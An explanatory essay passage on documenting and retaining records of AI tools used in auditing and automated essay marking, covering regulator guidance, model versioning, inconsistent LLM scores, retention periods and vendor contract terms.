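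The FRC's guidance on documenting AI tools partly addresses accountability. According to UKTN's *Audit regulator publishes first ever guidance on AI use* (2025), firms should record what a tool does, when to use it, how they developed and tested it, and how they make sure it works. Kingsley Napley (2025) adds that the records could include how far the tool's behaviour is "appropriately explainable". In one of the FRC's examples from 2026, the team records in the audit file that it used an AI tool on the board minutes and how the output affected its work, while the firm keeps the technical records centrally. This avoids repeating the same documents in thousands of files, but the audit file must identify the exact version of the tool, or nobody can match the file to the technical records later.

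An institution can't rely on rerunning the model to explain a mark. The supplier may have withdrawn the old version, and OpRaise found that some LLMs don't always give the same essay the same mark. If a rerun produces 63, that wouldn't show why the student first got 58, or even whether the 58 came from a fault or from chance variation.

Keeping records also carries risks. Essays, medical notes and bank statements are sensitive, and a larger archive does more damage if stolen. Timing every reviewer can feel like surveillance. But deleting records too early protects the institution more than the people it judges. The AI Act's six-month minimum may expire before a student discovers a problem, whereas American auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. A sensible minimum is the period in which someone can appeal or sue.

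The vendor initially holds much of this information, so the institution has to secure it in the contract. The contract should require the vendor to announce model updates in advance, allow the institution to test them before they take effect, and hand over the logs if the relationship ends. A state that buys scoring for millions of answers can insist on such terms. A university department with a standard subscription usually can't, so it has good reason to keep its own copies of what it submits and what comes back.
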